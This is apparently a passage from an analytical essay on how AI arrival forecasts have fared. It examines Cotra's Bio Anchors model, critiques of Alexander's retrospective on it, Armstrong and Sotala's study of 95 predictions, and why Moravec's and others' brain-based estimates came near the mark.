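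However, Cotra's adjustment wasn't the main problem, because the simple calculation still gives about 2037 with the 16-month figure unchanged. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Crox's figures aren't certain either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, but experiments by Patel and Han suggest a factor of only 1.9, which would move the corrected date to about 2034. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute would move it to about 2030.

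Alexander concludes that the anchors held up well and that one bad input made the result wrong, but this may overrate the anchors. Even at Crox's rates, developers at the end of 2026 were still about five orders of magnitude short of Cotra's 10^35. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, her estimate of the computing required was also thousands of times too high.

### Responses to the retrospective

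*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also reconsiders the report's critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing. Alexander thinks this turned out not to matter much. But Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms depended on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expected faster progress in algorithms and thought Cotra was overconfident because she used single values for important growth rates instead of a range.

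*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes that a single input was to blame. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by about a factor of two, because the guesses that are too high partly offset those that are too low. With five such guesses, the typical error in the answer is less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster has no idea what one of the quantities is, the answer can be wrong by any amount.

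The essay also criticises averaging over the anchors. More than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, worms whose nervous systems tell us little about how human intelligence evolved. Alexander had replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the forecast date. The essay compares this with an economist who assigns probability to both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens, then defends the resulting growth forecast because the two cancel out. The average might look sensible, but the essay argues that nobody should trust the rest of the economist's work.

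David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, found a more specific flaw, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other artificial devices and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improved enormously in between. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that biology can't show how much people know about building AI at a given time.

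The two sides also disagree about whether the change of method that Yudkowsky expected has happened. Alexander sees mostly smooth progress, with one modest break in about 2024, when developers began letting models use more computing on each answer. The reply counts this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. It cites an estimate that training GPT-5 took only two or three times as much computing as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that longer reasoning gave a large one-off gain but soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

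One criticism was that social pressure had determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. The argument was that a date around 2050 sounded reasonable in 2020, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had used the only suitable study she could find. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and discussion rather than new events. None of this proves that social pressure influenced her, but it does show that the inputs left plenty of room for judgement.

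Another user of her spreadsheet recalled changing each input to a value that seemed more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, intuition about the date probably comes first. The user said that working with the model had changed their intuition. Both accounts are plausible, so it is hard to give the model much credit for either date.

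### How other predictions did

Most predictions about AI have involved no calculation. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards, and reduced each to a single year. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Thirty-four of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

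They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was based on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Sotala (2016) confirmed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data led to the false result. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The clustering of predictions at 16 to 25 years doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

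Yudkowsky cites a similar rule from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Kurzweil's 2029 was 30 years away in 1999, and Bostrom's 2033 was 35 years away in 1998. Moravec allowed forty years in 1988 and forty again ten years later. The pattern is suspicious, but Kurzweil kept giving 2029 as the years passed, while someone following Platt's rule would have moved the date later. A habit of saying "thirty years" would also produce one accurate forecast, thirty years before AI arrives. If AI arrives around 2030, that habit would have made forecasts from around 2000 accurate by luck.

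Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasts like Bostrom's, which they described as "Moore's law hence AI". They argued that steady work by many engineers is fairly predictable but new ideas aren't, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when problems like the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. Forecasters can use a hardware trend to predict when AI will arrive only if they show that no such ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many didn't try. McCarthy's objection to Moravec was similar.

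But they praised forecasters who broke the problem into parts or made predictions that people could check along the way, and named Kurzweil as an example. Armstrong and colleagues later concluded that explicit models generally do better than expert judgement.

The sceptics' dates may turn out to be much less accurate than the brain-based forecasts of 1988 to 1999. Seven of the 95 predictions put AI after 2100, and some philosophers argued that it was impossible. If AI arrives around 2030, all seven predictions will be at least seventy years too late, a bigger error than in any of the brain-based forecasts. But an early arrival wouldn't disprove sceptics who, like McCarthy, only denied that anyone could know the date.

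### Explanations for a near miss

One explanation is that the reasoning was sound. AI did improve when researchers got far more computing power, and running a leading model seems to take roughly as much as Moravec estimated for a brain. Shulman made a similar point in 2021, observing that the AI boom depended heavily on computing and was happening in about the right range.

Even an accurate date for AI would be weak evidence for the brain estimate behind it. From Moravec's starting point in 1998, with computing power doubling every 18 months, an estimate of 10^12 ops gives a hardware date of 2014 and an estimate of 10^17 gives 2039. If software takes another 10 to 25 years, as Moravec's published dates imply, both estimates are compatible with AI in the 2030s or not long after. Almost any defensible brain estimate would therefore have looked reasonable, and most of the credit for an accurate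 date would belong to the claim that the lack of cheap computing was the main obstacle.

Part of the explanation is also that errors cancelled out. Graphics chips have fallen roughly five years behind a doubling every 18 months. Leaving out training was a much larger error. Moravec's $1,000 machine would do about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, while the largest training runs now take more than 10^26, at least 30,000 times as many. At one doubling every 18 months, that would add 22 years to the forecast. But companies now spend around $300 million on such a run, 300,000 times Moravec's budget, which brings the date forward by about 27 years.

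These two errors had to be similar in size, because developers train their models with as much computing as they can pay for. They also had a common cause, since larger training runs produced more useful models, which attracted money for still larger runs. So the cancellation wasn't pure luck, but it doesn't support Moravec's reasoning, because he expected AI to become practical when individual machines were cheap.

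The spending was also hard to foresee, even after it had begun. *On AI and Compute* discusses a calculation by Ryan Carey from the late 2010s, when the computing used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. Computing per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the increase came from bigger budgets. Carey thought even the largest companies could keep up that pace for only about two and a half more years. Growth did slow, but only to a doubling roughly every five months, still far faster than falling prices alone would allow.

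Selection is harder to rule out. If 95 predictions were spread evenly over a century, nine or ten would fall in any given decade, so some would look impressive whenever AI arrived. Published predictions aren't a fair sample of opinion either. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of those he surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala count the whole survey as a single prediction in their data.

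Moravec made so many forecasts that his apparent accuracy depends on which ones are quoted. Between 1976 and 1999 he used versions of the same argument to suggest human-equivalent hardware by about 1988 and by 1998, and he also named 2010, 2028, 2038, 2040 and 2050 as dates for machines as capable as people. Quoting only the date closest to the outcome will make him look more accurate than he was, and Yudkowsky's choice of 2010 makes him look less accurate. His later forecasts deserve more weight than the early ones because he had corrected his brain estimate and given up on a crash programme, but he made those changes after the first date had become implausible. A fair test of the method would need a list of every forecast that used it, drawn up before anyone knew when AI would arrive.
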